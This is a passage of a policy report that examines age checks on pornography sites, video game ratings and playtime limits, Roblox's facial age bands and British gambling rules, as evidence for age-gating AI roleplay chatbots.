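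Providers reply that they don't keep the data. Yoti (2025) says it saves nothing after a face estimate, that age checks in general "do not store or keep users’ personal information", and that users can look for providers with independent certification. The claim about face estimates matches Yoti's privacy policy. The general claim is too strong, because the same policy allows Yoti to keep data for 28 days for a manual ID review.

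Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, deny that child safety and privacy are a trade-off. They say companies must comply with both sets of laws, and that a check must be necessary and proportionate to the risks on the service. The British government told Coda Story that claims of widespread censorship were "wrong and misleading" and that the law requires "privacy-safe" checks. These statements describe companies' legal duties fairly, but even a lawful check requires adults to show their face or a document to a company they may never have heard of, and some will reasonably decline.

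Even so, EFF's objection is weaker for explicit roleplay than for the internet as a whole. Most adults give up very little privacy when a check covers one clearly adult product, runs on their phone and returns only a yes or no. They would give up much more if the same company demanded a passport before anyone could talk to a chatbot on any topic.

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, proposes a "child flag" that parents would switch on when they set up a phone or computer. Apps with age-restricted content would have to look for the flag and block anyone who had it. Adults wouldn't have to prove their age, and nobody would collect new data. Parents would have to set the flag only once per device and wouldn't need to have heard of any particular roleplay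 app, which is an advantage because many don't know that their child uses one. But a teenager who buys a second-hand phone, or whose parents never switch the flag on, would count as an adult everywhere.

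## What happened when pornography sites were age-gated?

Age checks on pornography sites are the closest thing to a large trial of age gating for permissive roleplay products. The sites offer sexual material that adults may lawfully see and children may not, and a user who meets an age gate on one site can open another in seconds. Since 2023, twenty-five American states have passed laws requiring these sites to check ages, and the UK's requirement took full effect in July 2025. The American evidence is better on how adults respond when a site shuts them out, while the British evidence covers children better.

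### The American laws

Louisiana's law took effect first, in January 2023, and most of the other states copied its wording. The laws generally apply to sites where at least a third of the material is pornographic. These sites must use government ID or something comparable to confirm that users are 18 or over, and can face fines of thousands of dollars a day if they don't. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's version in June 2025.

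Pornhub, the largest site, blocked everyone in most of these states, including adults, instead of checking ages. XVideos and XNXX, the next largest, ignored the laws. In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) suggest that the Czech company that owns both sites was relying on foreign companies being hard to sue. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, is also foreign (Canadian), but they suspect that defying the laws was riskier for it because Pornhub is famous and had already faced scrutiny over child abuse videos.

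Brown and colleagues used browsing records from Comscore, a company that recruits people to install tracking software. The records cover 554,866 devices between January 2022 and December 2024. For each of 15 states, the researchers compared weekly minutes on adult sites with those on devices in states where Pornhub was still open, from 16 weeks before Pornhub blocked the state to eight weeks after. For Louisiana, where Pornhub stayed open with an age check, they used the date of the law instead. Time on Pornhub had followed similar trends in both groups before the blocks, so the open states are a reasonable guide to what would have happened otherwise.

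The tracking software records visits even when the user has a VPN on, and Comscore uses the panellist's home location, not the location the website sees. The researchers could therefore count someone in Texas who reached Pornhub by appearing to be in California.

### Where the hours went

Brown and colleagues divided the time people had been spending on the 25 most popular adult sites, which accounted for about three-quarters of all time spent on adult sites.

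| What happened to the time | Hours out of every 100 |
|---|---|
| It was already on sites that never restricted access | 50 |
| It continued on restricted sites, apparently by VPN | 30 |
| It moved from restricted to unrestricted sites | 10 |
| It stopped | 10 |

Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, but time on all adult sites fell by only 8%, so Pornhub's figures alone would make the laws look much more effective than they were.

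The 30-hour figure is less certain than the rest of the table. Comscore doesn't record whether a VPN is on, so the researchers counted all the time that remained on restricted sites as VPN use. Their figures imply that just over half of that time was on sites other than Pornhub, where time fell by only about a fifth. Some of those sites may have been letting adults in after a check, which isn't circumvention. The researchers also classified sites partly by visiting them in May 2026, so a few may not have had any restrictions in 2023 or 2024. The true VPN figure is probably somewhat below 30 hours. It is still large, because 46% of the time spent on Pornhub remained after a block that had no lawful way through it in nearly every state studied.

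Brown and colleagues found no meaningful movement to sites outside the top 25, although critics often warn that age checks push people towards obscure sites with worse material. But users had little reason to look further, because two of the world's most famous pornography sites were still open in these states.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) found effects in the same direction in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*. They used Google search data to compare states that had passed laws with a weighted mix of states that hadn't, chosen to resemble them. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied were 51% lower than expected, while searches for the main site that didn't comply were 48.1% higher and searches for VPNs were 23.6% higher. The results held when they repeated the analysis with many other reasonable methods.

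The fall and the rise in searches don't cancel out, because each is a percentage of a different starting level. Google also judges location by internet address, so a Texan who switches on a VPN disappears from the Texas figures, which exaggerates the drop in searches. Brown and colleagues report that Agarwal and co-authors (2026) compared website traffic in five states with age-gating laws and ten without, and also found a shift to sites that ignored the laws, along with a fall in total visits to 24 popular sites.

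### A block is not a check

Pornhub closed its site to users in Texas, so adults there could not get in by showing an ID. They could only use a VPN or go to another site, so the American results measure how adults respond to a closure. If Pornhub had offered an age check, some of the VPN users would presumably have taken it. The results therefore probably overstate how many adults would evade an age check on a roleplay service, though other adults would refuse to take one.

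For a 15-year-old, however, a block and a well-run check have much the same effect, since neither lets him in. Comscore doesn't track devices that belong to minors, so the American results are a good guide to minors only if minors behave like adults. Brown and colleagues found two pieces of indirect evidence, which conflict. People aged 18 to 24 cut their use less than people aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But use fell more on desktop computers in homes with children than in homes without, which might mean that children using the family computer gave up more readily. The researchers call this evidence inconclusive. In every group they examined, total time fell by 15% or less.

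The data have other gaps. Desktops and laptops made up 87% of the devices, whereas Pornhub says about 92% of its American visits come from mobile devices. The software also missed private browsing windows, which many people use to view pornography. Eight weeks is also too short to show whether people later return to old habits or lose interest in finding ways around the age checks.

The figures allow a rough guess at what would have happened if every big site had complied. Of every 50 hours spent on restricted sites, 30 continued, 10 moved to open sites and 10 stopped. If XVideos, XNXX and the others had also blocked these states and their users had behaved the same way, about 60 of every 100 hours would have continued by VPN. Between 20 and 40 would have stopped, depending on whether the people who had been moving to open sites gave up or found smaller ones. Full compliance might therefore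 have made the laws two to four times as effective, but most of the viewing would still have continued.

An age check built into the phone or computer could work even when someone uses a VPN, because the device would report the user's age wherever the user appeared to be. Brown and colleagues point out that this would do nothing about sites that ignore the law.

### Real checks in Britain

In the UK, most large sites kept their adult users and checked their ages, which is much closer to what roleplay companies propose. Pornhub did this too, but stopped accepting new British users in February 2026. According to Ofcom, 41 of the country's 100 most popular pornography sites had checks in August 2025, a month after the requirement took full effect, and 64 had them by June 2026. Another ten had blocked British users, and the remaining 26 were open to anybody. The top ten sites, which receive around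 a fifth of British visitors to adult sites, all had checks.

Smaller sites were much less likely to comply. Ofcom grouped just over 200 popular sites by their traffic before the law and found that about 90% of the busier ones had age checks, compared with no more than a quarter of the quieter ones. It estimates that people in the UK visit around 20,000 pornography sites, so most sites fall outside any top 100. Even within the top 100, the number of sites with checks has been falling since January 2026, as sites without checks become popular enough to displace those with them.

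Ofcom used estimates from the analytics company Similarweb to track traffic to roughly 21,000 adult sites, and found that daily visitors fell by about a third after age checks began. It also looked more closely at 58 sites where it knew whether checks were in place. Traffic fell sharply at the sites with checks and stayed roughly level overall at the 17 without. Traffic rose at ten of those 17, by between 8% and 365%, and one went from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000.

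The British fall of a third and the American fall of 10% measure different things, because Similarweb misses people who connected to a VPN before they started browsing. If Comscore had missed all VPN use in the same way, it would not have recorded the 30 hours of VPN use in the American table, and the researchers would have reported a fall of 40% instead of the real 10%. The British figure could also leave out a good deal of VPN use, although British adults have less need of a VPN because they can take the age check.

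Some of the decline in traffic probably reflects people watching less pornography. Ofcom reports that in a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity, 47% of adults said they had watched less since the checks began. That is a mixed result for a policy aimed at children, because the traffic data can't separate adults from minors, and many of the missing visitors must be adults who could have passed a check but preferred not to.

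### What the tracked children did

The best evidence on children comes from Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026). Between October 2025 and March 2026, researchers put tracking software on the phones, tablets and computers of 701 children aged 8 to 14 and recorded what each child visited over 28 days.

In that month, 54 of the children, or 8%, opened at least one pornography site. Among 13- and 14-year-olds, the share was 13%. About half of the 54 visited only sites with age checks. The other 26 visited sites without checks, so they most likely saw pornography. They spent an average of 14 minutes on those sites over the month.

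Most visits were short, with a median of five seconds. Of 4,062 visits, 65% lasted under ten seconds and another 22% lasted under 30. Ofcom interprets this as children moving quickly from site to site, looking for one that would let them in. That seems likely for many of the visits, but the software recorded a visit whenever a page was open for a second, so some were probably accidental clicks. The researchers had also changed their methods since an earlier round of tracking, so there is no comparable figure from before the age checks, and five-second visits may have been common when every site was open.

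Five children took part in both rounds and visited pornography sites in both. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 in the first round to eight in the second. Pornhub's age check is the obvious explanation, because the children hadn't lost interest in pornography, and four of the five visited more sites in the second round. One 14-year-old boy spent 26 minutes on pornography sites in the first round, all on Pornhub. In the second, the check kept him off Pornhub, but he spent an hour across 25 sites, including 25 minutes on one with no check.

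Of the 257 sites the children visited, 121 (47%) had no age check, 118 had one, and 18 had blocked British users. The sites without a check received 1,137 of the visits, or 28%. The children therefore encountered checks and blocks much more often than open sites, although one open site is enough for a child looking for pornography.

Where a site puts its gate also seems to matter. Some sites show a blank page until the user passes the check (a front gate), some show blurred pictures, and some show clear but supposedly non-pornographic pictures (an image gate). Based on Ofcom's totals, children who encountered each type spent very roughly eight minutes on sites with a front gate, six on sites with blurred pictures and 20 on sites with an image gate. The children on image-gated sites may have kept browsing because they thought they would get in, but they still spent more time with whatever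 the site displayed. This is a reason for a roleplay company not to put a gallery of its raciest characters in front of its age check.

Several kinds of children are missing from these figures, and they are likely to be the ones who watch most:

- The study stopped at 14. Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement report 2* takes its figures for 15- to 17-year-olds from a separate commercial panel and warns against comparing the two. Older teenagers have more interest in pornography than 9-year-olds and, as the VPN surveys suggest, more ways to reach it.
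- On an iPhone or iPad, switching on a personal VPN switched off the tracker, so a child who got past a check in this way would have disappeared from the data.
- One child spent almost 16 hours on pornography sites in the month. The researchers left that child out of the averages because the total would have swamped everybody else's.

All of the children also knew they were being tracked, so the real numbers are probably higher. The study can't show how the checks affected the age group that most needs them.

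### How children find the open sites

Search engines make the remaining sites without age checks easy to find. Among the tracked children who visited pornography sites, 62% came straight from a search engine at least once. One evening, another 14-year-old boy searched Google for "video for age verification", apparently hoping to find a clip to fool a face scan. He then searched for pornography and opened 21 sites, returning to Google whenever he reached an age check, until he settled on a page without one.

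Ofcom ran similar searches in May 2026 without logging in. A third of the first-page Google results for general pornography terms led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British users, and 90% of the searches returned at least one such site. Searches about getting round age checks did so 78% of the time. Early results for Bing were no better.

British law requires search engines to minimise children's exposure to pornography, but not to check ages before showing links to it. Google and Bing turn on stricter settings for users they infer to be children, but this doesn't help when a child is logged out. Both have agreed to work with Ofcom on making sites without age checks harder to find.

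### Why a site might prefer not to check

Age checks are cheap, and companies lose more from visitors who leave than they spend on the checks. Among the companies that gave Ofcom enough information, the median cost was about 6p per check, and none paid more than 30p. Reported set-up costs were mostly in the tens of thousands of pounds.

Suppose a free site has 100,000 British users a year, and each brings in 50p of advertising revenue. (These figures are invented for illustration.) If half the users take a check and half leave, the site spends £3,000 on checks and loses £25,000 in revenue. If it has no accounts and can't recognise returning users, it may have to check them again. At one check a month, checking the remaining users would cost £36,000 a year, more than the £25,000 they bring in. A site this small might well decide to block the UK or ignore the law.

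Subscription sites are in a much better position because they already have accounts and payment systems, earn more from each customer, and can use the customer's credit card as proof of age. One company told Ofcom that its revenue had held steady despite lower traffic because the users who stayed were more engaged. A roleplay service funded by subscriptions could probably absorb the cost of age checks too, but one that depends on a large free audience would find it harder.

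Sites that comply also lose visitors to sites that don't. As more of the big sites comply, fewer open sites remain to share those visitors, so holding out becomes more profitable. The regulator therefore can't rely on companies to follow the market leaders.

### Fines and what they achieve

Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. By July 2026 it had opened 23 investigations covering 88 adult sites, and 73% of those sites had added age checks or blocked British users. It had fined seven providers between £50,000 and £1.35 million each, and said it was prioritising sites that were gaining users because they had no checks.

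The fines have continued since. In September, Ofcom (2026) fined the provider of the site Xgroovy £730,000, including £30,000 for ignoring a request for information. The provider had by then introduced checks, and it later blocked the UK altogether. On 27 November the provider of Porntrex received fines totalling £285,000, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Three days later, Ferguson (2026) reported that the latest round of fines, issued to four porn companies, totalled £875,000.

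In September, Ofcom (2026) began investigating whether Aylo, Pornhub's owner, had met its duty to keep children away from pornography, even though the site has age checks. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, but it is a reason not to assume that a site with age checks keeps children out.

Companies rarely pay their fines. Griffiths (2026), who runs online safety at the regulator, gave the totals up to 6 October in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee. The regulator had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, worth over £7 million. Two of the providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of the amount due. These figures cover every kind of fine under the Act, not only those on pornography sites. Most of the companies are overseas and have no British assets to seize, and some have deliberately set themselves up in countries where it is hard to find out who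 owns them.

Yet many of the companies that don't pay still change their sites. AVS Group, which Ofcom fined £1 million, added checks to all 18 of the sites under investigation but missed the deadline for paying, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd’s compliance*. This makes sense because Ofcom can also ask a court to cut off a site's British income or have the site blocked, but only while the site is breaking the law. A company that adds checks removes that threat even if it doesn't pay the fine.

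Griffiths suggested several changes to the law. One would let the regulator seek these court orders over unpaid fines alone. Another would make clear that an order can cover copies of a blocked site at new addresses without a fresh hearing. Both would help, but the courts would still be slow. The Porntrex fines came a year after the investigation opened, and in that time a site without age checks can draw many visitors from its rivals.

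### Why good gates haven't kept children out

Ofcom concluded that age checks work on individual sites when companies set them up properly, but not yet across the sector. Both halves of that can be true because a child's chance of finding pornography depends on how many sites he tries. Suppose every gate is perfect, and each search result has the same independent chance of leading to an open site:

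| Share of results that are open | Finds one in 1 try | Finds one in 5 tries | Finds one in 21 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 86% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 89% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 19% |

The top row matches the share of open sites in Ofcom's Google searches, and 21 is the number of sites that the boy opened in one evening. With today's open share of 33%, perfect gates would stop two-thirds of children who try one site but almost none who try 21. Cutting the share to 10% would make gates much more likely to stop a child who gives up after five attempts, but would hardly improve the chance of stopping that boy. The share would have to fall to about 3% for gates to stop him more than half the time.

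At their current level, the gates still protect young children who click on a link by accident, and they probably turn away some older children who are only mildly curious, but they don't stop persistent ones.

The calculation also suggests that more effort would help more if it were directed at search engines. Improving the check on Pornhub would not change the table, which already assumes that every gate is perfect, and investigating 88 sites out of 20,000 changes it slowly. Search engines could change it much faster because they control which sites appear on the first page of results. Two companies could push thousands of open sites off that page without finding their owners or collecting fines.

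## What do video game ratings and playtime limits show?

A roleplay company that wants to offer teenagers some of its characters has to check users' ages, as an all-adult pornography site does, but it also has to decide which characters are suitable. Game companies have used age ratings to make similar decisions about games since the 1990s, and some governments also limit how long minors may play. Roblox, a platform where users make and play games, now scans people's faces to sort them into age bands. A roleplay company would need to sort its users in a similar way if it ran separate versions for different ages.

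### How a game gets its rating

The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), founded by the games industry, rates games in North America. ESRB's *Ratings Process* describes the procedure for boxed games. The publisher fills in a questionnaire about content such as violence, sex, language and gambling, and sends a video that includes the most extreme content. At least three trained raters watch the video and recommend an age category, such as Mature (17 and over), with short descriptions of the content. The publisher can accept the rating or change the game and resubmit it.

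Pan-European Game Information (PEGI) rates video games in most of Europe. Its examiners also play the game before they issue a licence, a process that takes 4 to 10 working days, according to Ask About Games' *PEGI Ratings Offer Parents Much More Than Age Limits*.

Games sold only as downloads get a much quicker check. Their developers fill in a questionnaire from the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which ESRB, PEGI and other rating organisations share, and immediately get a rating for each region. The reporter who tried it for TechRadar's *The secret world of video game age ratings and banning games* answered questions about blood, sexual activity and swastikas and got a PEGI 12. Staff can test a game after release and correct its rating, but they can't test every game. PEGI (2026) counts tens of thousands of games in console stores, hundreds of thousands in mobile stores, and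 several million on platforms where users make the games.

The ESRB can fine a publisher up to $1 million for hiding content in a boxed game. Console makers probably have more influence. Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo all refuse games rated Adults Only, so studios usually avoid that rating, according to the trade publication Game Developer. Apple and Google could put similar pressure on chatbot apps, though not on web-based chatbots.

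### Do shops and parents act on the ratings?

Shops mostly enforce video game age ratings. According to ESRB's *Ratings*, the US Federal Trade Commission found that shops turned away 87% of under-17s who tried to buy a Mature-rated game. The figure comes from a 2011 undercover shopping study, according to ESRB's own history, when many more people bought games over a counter. About one attempt in eight succeeded even though a shop assistant could see the customer.

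Most parents know video game ratings, but they follow them less consistently. In a 2025 survey that ESRB cites, 83% of American parents whose children play games knew the ratings, and 77% said they regularly checked them before buying. PEGI found that about 80% of European parents recognised its labels, but only half of those, or about 40% of all parents surveyed, said they always followed the guidance. Parents probably overstate their diligence in such surveys, so the real share may be lower.

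Fewer parents manage what happens inside a game. Only 30% of the European parents used settings or parental tools to control their child's contact with strangers. Parents also prefer to decide for themselves, and just 11% would accept restrictions from an outside body that they could not override. Game ratings fit this preference because they are mostly advice, but advice is not enough for a company that wants to keep 15-year-olds out of erotic roleplay.

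### The missing loot-box labels

Loot boxes are in-game purchases that give the player a random reward, and critics liken them to gambling. Since 2020, ESRB and PEGI have required a label on games that sell them. Developers know whether their games have loot boxes, so this should be one of the easiest things to label correctly.

*Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) checked whether popular games known to contain loot boxes carried the loot box warning label on their Google app store pages. *Shopping around for loot box presence warning labels* (Xiao, 2023) repeated the check on four other stores.

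| Store | Games with loot boxes that had the label |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 89% |
| Sony | 70% |
| Nintendo | 54% |
| Google Play | 29% |
| Epic Games | 7% |

Much of the failure on Google Play resulted from IARC's policy of requiring the label only for games submitted for rating after February 2022. Older games, including many of the biggest, could keep selling loot boxes without one. Xiao counts these games as non-compliant, which is harsh on developers who followed the rule but fair from a parent's point of view. ESRB also declined to label older games, while PEGI labelled many of them retroactively. The same gap would be much worse for a chatbot service that stays online for years and changes constantly.

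The British government then asked the industry to regulate itself. Xiao and Lund (2025), in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, tested the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games before and after new industry rules took effect in July 2024. They played each game for an hour and gave their age as 17 whenever a game asked. Of the games with loot boxes, 23.5% disclosed them, and none sought a parent's consent before letting an apparent minor buy one. They sent evidence of the breaches to the trade body and to Apple, but every game that had not met the rules before they took effect was still breaking them months later.

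Legal requirements have a mixed record. Xiao reports that 95.6% of top iPhone games with loot boxes disclosed the odds of winning each item in China, where the law requires it, compared with 64% in the UK, where only Apple required it. Belgium tried to ban loot boxes under its gambling law, but 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games there were still selling them in 2022. Rules seem to achieve little without enforcement, whether they come from a trade body or a parliament.

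### Limits on playing time

Some governments have tried to restrict hours instead of content. From November 2019, China required game companies to stop under-18s from playing for more than 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and from playing at all between 10 pm and 8 am. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, tested whether the rules worked. Unity, whose software many developers use to build games, gave them anonymised records of 7 billion hours of play in China across 2.4 billion player profiles, from the 11 weeks before the rules began and the 11 weeks after.

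The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. The share of profiles with heavy play in a given week rose slightly, from 0.77% before the rules to 0.88% after. It rose more in Russia, Belgium and Sweden over the same weeks, so the rules probably didn't cause the increase. Heavy play also didn't fall when China tightened the limit in 2021 to one hour on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

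This study's data can't show that the limits failed, although people often cite it as proof. The records don't include players' ages, and most players are adults. The Chinese company Tencent reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. Suppose minors made up 6.4% of the profiles in the Unity data and were as likely as adults to play heavily. If the rules had stopped all heavy play by minors, the overall share of profiles with heavy play would have fallen from 0.77% to 0.72%, a change much smaller than the ordinary variation from week to week. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that adults could be masking an effect on minors, but still think an ineffective policy is the most plausible explanation. They may be right, since minors could have borrowed adults' accounts or moved to games by small companies that ignored the rules, but data almost entirely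 from adults are poorly suited to testing this.

The evidence from South Korea is better because researchers there knew participants' ages. From November 2011, the country's "shutdown law" barred under-16s from online computer games between midnight and 6 am. Choi, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use*, used annual surveys of about 244,000 adolescents to compare changes among those aged 15 or below with changes among older teenagers, whom the law didn't cover. In 2012, daily internet use fell 3.6 minutes more in the younger group. By 2014, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The law had no detectable effect on internet addiction or sleep.

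Lee, Kim and Hong (2017), in *Ex-post evaluation of illegalizing juvenile online game after midnight*, looked only at 2011 and 2012 and found tiny effects. Young people slept 1.5 minutes longer and were 0.7 percentage points less likely to be addicted to the internet, but 1.6 percentage points more likely to be among the heaviest internet users.

Both studies measured internet use as a whole, so a boy who switched from games to videos at midnight would show no change in either. Many young people may have done this. The law didn't cover mobile games, and by the time the government decided to drop it, young people had shifted to streaming, social media and web comics, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *South Korea plans to abolish gaming curfew*. The law ended on 1 January 2022, leaving a system that lets parents choose which hours to block (Han, 2021, *Shutdown System Abolished from 2022...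 Only the 'Game Time Selection System' Remains*).

A companion company could fairly easily enforce a time limit on its own accounts, but it could not control whether a teenager then went to sleep or opened another app.

### Roblox's age bands

In November 2025, Roblox (2025) announced that users would have to pass a facial age check to chat, though those aged 13 and over could show ID instead. The requirement began in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands in December and went global in January 2026. The check puts each user in one of six age bands: under 9, 9–12, 13–15, 16–17, 18–20, or 21 and over. Users can chat with people in their own and nearby bands. For example, a user estimated to be 12 can chat with people up to age 15 but no one older, unless an exception for people they know applies.

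The company's 2026 reply to Ofcom gives the software's mean absolute error for under-18s as 1.4 years. Roblox took this figure from tests by the Age Check Certification Scheme, the body that ran the Australian trial. It is a good result for face scans, but the bands for older children are only two to four years wide. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, which would give a standard deviation of about 1.75 years. Even children exactly in the middle of a band would often end up in the wrong one:

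| Band | Age at the middle | Placed in the wrong band |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 | 11 | 25% |
| 13–15 | 14½ | 39% |
| 16–17 | 17 | 57% |

Many of these mistakes are harmless because neighbouring bands can chat with each other anyway, but some are not. On the same assumptions, about 20% of children aged 14½ would be estimated to be 16 or over, and the rules Roblox described to Ofcom let 16- and 17-year-olds chat with people aged up to 24.

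Reports of errors began within days of the global launch. Engadget's *Roblox's age verification system is reportedly a trainwreck* relayed WIRED magazine's findings that the system was classifying some children as adults and some adults as children, and that one boy had fooled it by drawing stubble and a moustache on his face. An American mother told the games site Destructoid that the software had estimated her 10-year-old daughter to be 16 and overwritten the age she had entered for her. A six-year error should happen only about once in 3,000 checks if errors follow a bell curve, but a platform that checks ten million children would still make thousands of them.

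WIRED also found people on eBay selling accounts already verified as belonging to children as young as 9, for as little as $4, according to FlowingData's *Age verification on Roblox using AI is not good* (2026). An adult could use one to talk to children, so on Roblox an adult who passes as a child is at least as dangerous as a child who passes as an adult. A high challenge age doesn't stop such an adult. One-to-one chatbots don't have this problem, because an adult in the teen version has no children to talk to.

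Roblox admitted to Ofcom that the age-check software makes mistakes and that people share accounts and devices. Adults can reset their check once, and parents can correct their child's age once. The company also watches how people play and may ask for another check when an account's behaviour doesn't match its age band. Because the requirement is worldwide, nobody can avoid it with a VPN. Roblox said it was still assessing the overall effect of the checks.

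Roblox told S&P Global that more than half of its daily users had completed an age check by April 2026. Daily users had meanwhile fallen from about 152 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 132 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Roblox shows off Persona age estimation as it launches age-based accounts*. The checks may not explain the whole 13% drop, since the earlier quarter includes the northern summer holidays. Roblox kept the checks despite the drop, and in June it introduced accounts that also restrict which games children can open, based on the games' content ratings.

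The Straits Times' *Australia secures court-enforceable child safety undertaking from Roblox* (2026) says that Australia's eSafety regulator reported in August that adults on Roblox could still send connection requests to young children without a parent's consent, and that adults and children could interact on forums outside the games. Better face scans wouldn't have fixed this, because adults could reach children through features other than the age-banded chat. A chatbot company could easily make the same mistake by restricting a teenager's text chats while applying adult rules to voice calls or picture generation.

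Roblox signed an undertaking that a court can enforce. According to the security company Bitdefender (2026), it had three months to restrict contact between adults and children, make children's accounts private by default and submit its safety controls, including age estimation, to an outside audit. Roblox said it believed it was already complying with Australian law.

### Can a rating describe a chatbot?

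A game's developers make every scene before the raters see it, so the publisher can submit the most extreme ones. If a later add-on contains stronger material than the rating allows, ESRB requires the publisher to submit that too. A roleplay company can't do either with confidence, because the model writes the scenes as people use it. The developer could truthfully answer "no" to a question about sexual activity because nobody at the company has written any, but the character might still produce some later. Players' conversations and creations are the parts of a game most like a chatbot, and ESRB typically leaves both out of its ratings, according to *Game Developer*.

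eSafety (2026) found that the four companion services it questioned had no robust age checks and relied on either app-store ratings or users stating their own age. Google's store uses IARC ratings and Apple's uses its own system, so the same chatbot can have a different rating in each. At the time of Xiao and Lund's audit, Apple's highest rating was 17+, so a 17-year-old could download any app in its store. Apple has since added an 18+ rating. Store ratings also don't restrict access to a chatbot's website.

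Raters could copy the method for boxed games and judge each character by the most extreme thing it can be made to write. On a permissive service, a determined user can probably get almost any character to write sexual content, so nearly all of them would get an adult rating. That would be a sound reason to put the whole service behind an age gate, but it wouldn't help a company choose characters for teenagers. To do that, raters would need to know how often a character writes something unsuitable in ordinary use, which they can only estimate from a sample of conversations.

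Take an invented character, a pirate captain whom a company wants to offer to 13- to 17-year-olds. The company will allow at most 1% of conversations to become sexually explicit (a lenient limit, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple). How often they do depends on the user:

| What the user does | Share of conversations | Explicit before update | Explicit after update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticks to the adventure | 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
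| Flirts | 9% | 2% | 10% |
| Tries to get explicit content | 1% | 20% | 60% |
| All users | 100% | 0.5% | 1.6% |

Testers hold 300 conversations, with the three kinds of user in realistic proportions, and pass the captain if no more than three turn explicit. His true rate is 0.5%, so he has about a 95% chance of passing, and he gets a teen rating. The company then updates its model to write better romance, which more than triples the rate and puts it over the limit. The label stays the same because nobody has edited the character.

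Repeating the test with another 300 conversations may not reveal the problem, because the captain would still pass about 30% of the time by luck. With 3,000 conversations and a limit of 30, he would pass less than 1% of the time. But if the testers always stick to the adventure, they will find no change however many conversations they hold.

Software can play the user, so a company could test a popular character at this scale. Running 3,000 conversations with each of the 1,000 most popular characters would take three million conversations per update. Doing the same for all 18 million characters on Character.AI would take 54 billion, so a company would have to restrict teenagers to a tested list. Simulated teenagers may be tamer or less patient than real ones, and short test chats would miss the decline with prolonged use that Common Sense Media found in teen companions.

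A workable rating would therefore have to expire whenever the company changed the model, the filter or the character, and the tests would need to cover long conversations and flirtatious and persistent users. An outside body should probably choose the test conversations, because a company that knows the test in advance can train its model to pass.

Product features are much easier to rate. In June 2026 PEGI added criteria for paid random items, unrestricted communication, and designs that reward players for coming back every day or take things away if they don't. It planned to start re-rating some existing games in October. The "streaks" and relationship levels on Grok's companions closely resemble those daily rewards. A company knows whether its chatbot has these features, and a label for them would stay accurate when the model is updated. The label would not cover a character who begs the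 user not to log off, because that comes from the model's writing. Raters would need to check for that separately, perhaps with a test like CoMPASS, which measures whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment.

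## What does gambling regulation show about protecting adults as well as minors?

Age checks on pornography sites only need to keep minors out, but gambling regulators also have to protect adults, who can lose their savings. In Great Britain, a gambling website must keep children out, let adults block their own access, offer them spending limits and watch for signs of harm. A roleplay company would need similar protections for adults if, as the trials on emotional dependence suggest, its products can harm them too.

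Many adults still come to harm. SBC News' *Heavily-criticised GSGB reveals problem gambling rate in UK for 2025 was 2.4%* (2026) reported that 59% of British adults had gambled in the past year. The survey has been criticised, as the headline indicates, but a problem gambling rate of 2.4% would mean about 1.3 million adults, which is within the range of 1.0 to 1.5 million given in the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026). That report describes harms such as borrowing to gamble, lying to relatives and, at the extreme, suicide.

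### Identity checks before the first bet

An online gambling company in Britain must confirm a customer's name, address and date of birth before the customer can gamble. It can usually do this by comparing the details with credit files, the electoral roll or similar records. If it finds no match, which is more likely for an 18-year-old who has never borrowed money or registered to vote, it asks for ID. In betting shops, the challenge age is 25, so staff must check the age of anyone who looks younger than that.

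Gambling companies can identify their customers much more easily than chatbot companies can, because money changes hands. Gamblers have to pay in and hope to be paid out, so they have a good reason to give their real name and a bank account that matches it. A 15-year-old who borrows his father's account can place bets, but the winnings will go to his father. Someone using a free chatbot expects no money back and can give any name. A roleplay company that charges for subscriptions has a little more evidence of who its users are.

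### Where children still gamble

The Gambling Commission, Britain's gambling regulator, surveys pupils aged 11 to 17 every year. In 2026, 3,867 of them filled in a questionnaire in class. *Fewer British Teenagers Are Gambling With Their Own Money, UKGC Survey Finds* (Mullan, 2026) reports that 26% had spent their own money on gambling in the past year, down from 30% in the 2025 survey. Most of this gambling was legal or informal. Arcade machines such as penny pushers and claw grabs were the most common kind (19%), followed by bets with friends or family (11%). Only 5% had spent their own money on age-restricted gambling.

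Among the pupils, 3% had used an online betting site and 3% an online casino site. Of those who had used a betting or casino site, played online bingo or bet on esports, 29% had used a parent's account with permission and 8% had used one without permission. Parents are also involved in offline gambling, and 73% of the pupils with any experience of gambling had gambled with a parent or guardian.

These low figures are encouraging but don't prove that identity checks work. There is no comparison group of British teenagers with access to betting sites that don't check identity, and fewer teenagers may want to play online roulette than to watch pornography or roleplay with an AI character.

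Bjoerck (2026), in *Fact or fantasy?*, reports that industry analysts doubt some of the survey's numbers. Bjoerck also says that 74% of pupils had "never gambled", which can't be right if, as Mullan reports, 55% had some experience of gambling. The 74% is almost certainly the share who had not spent their own money on gambling in the past year, since 26% had.

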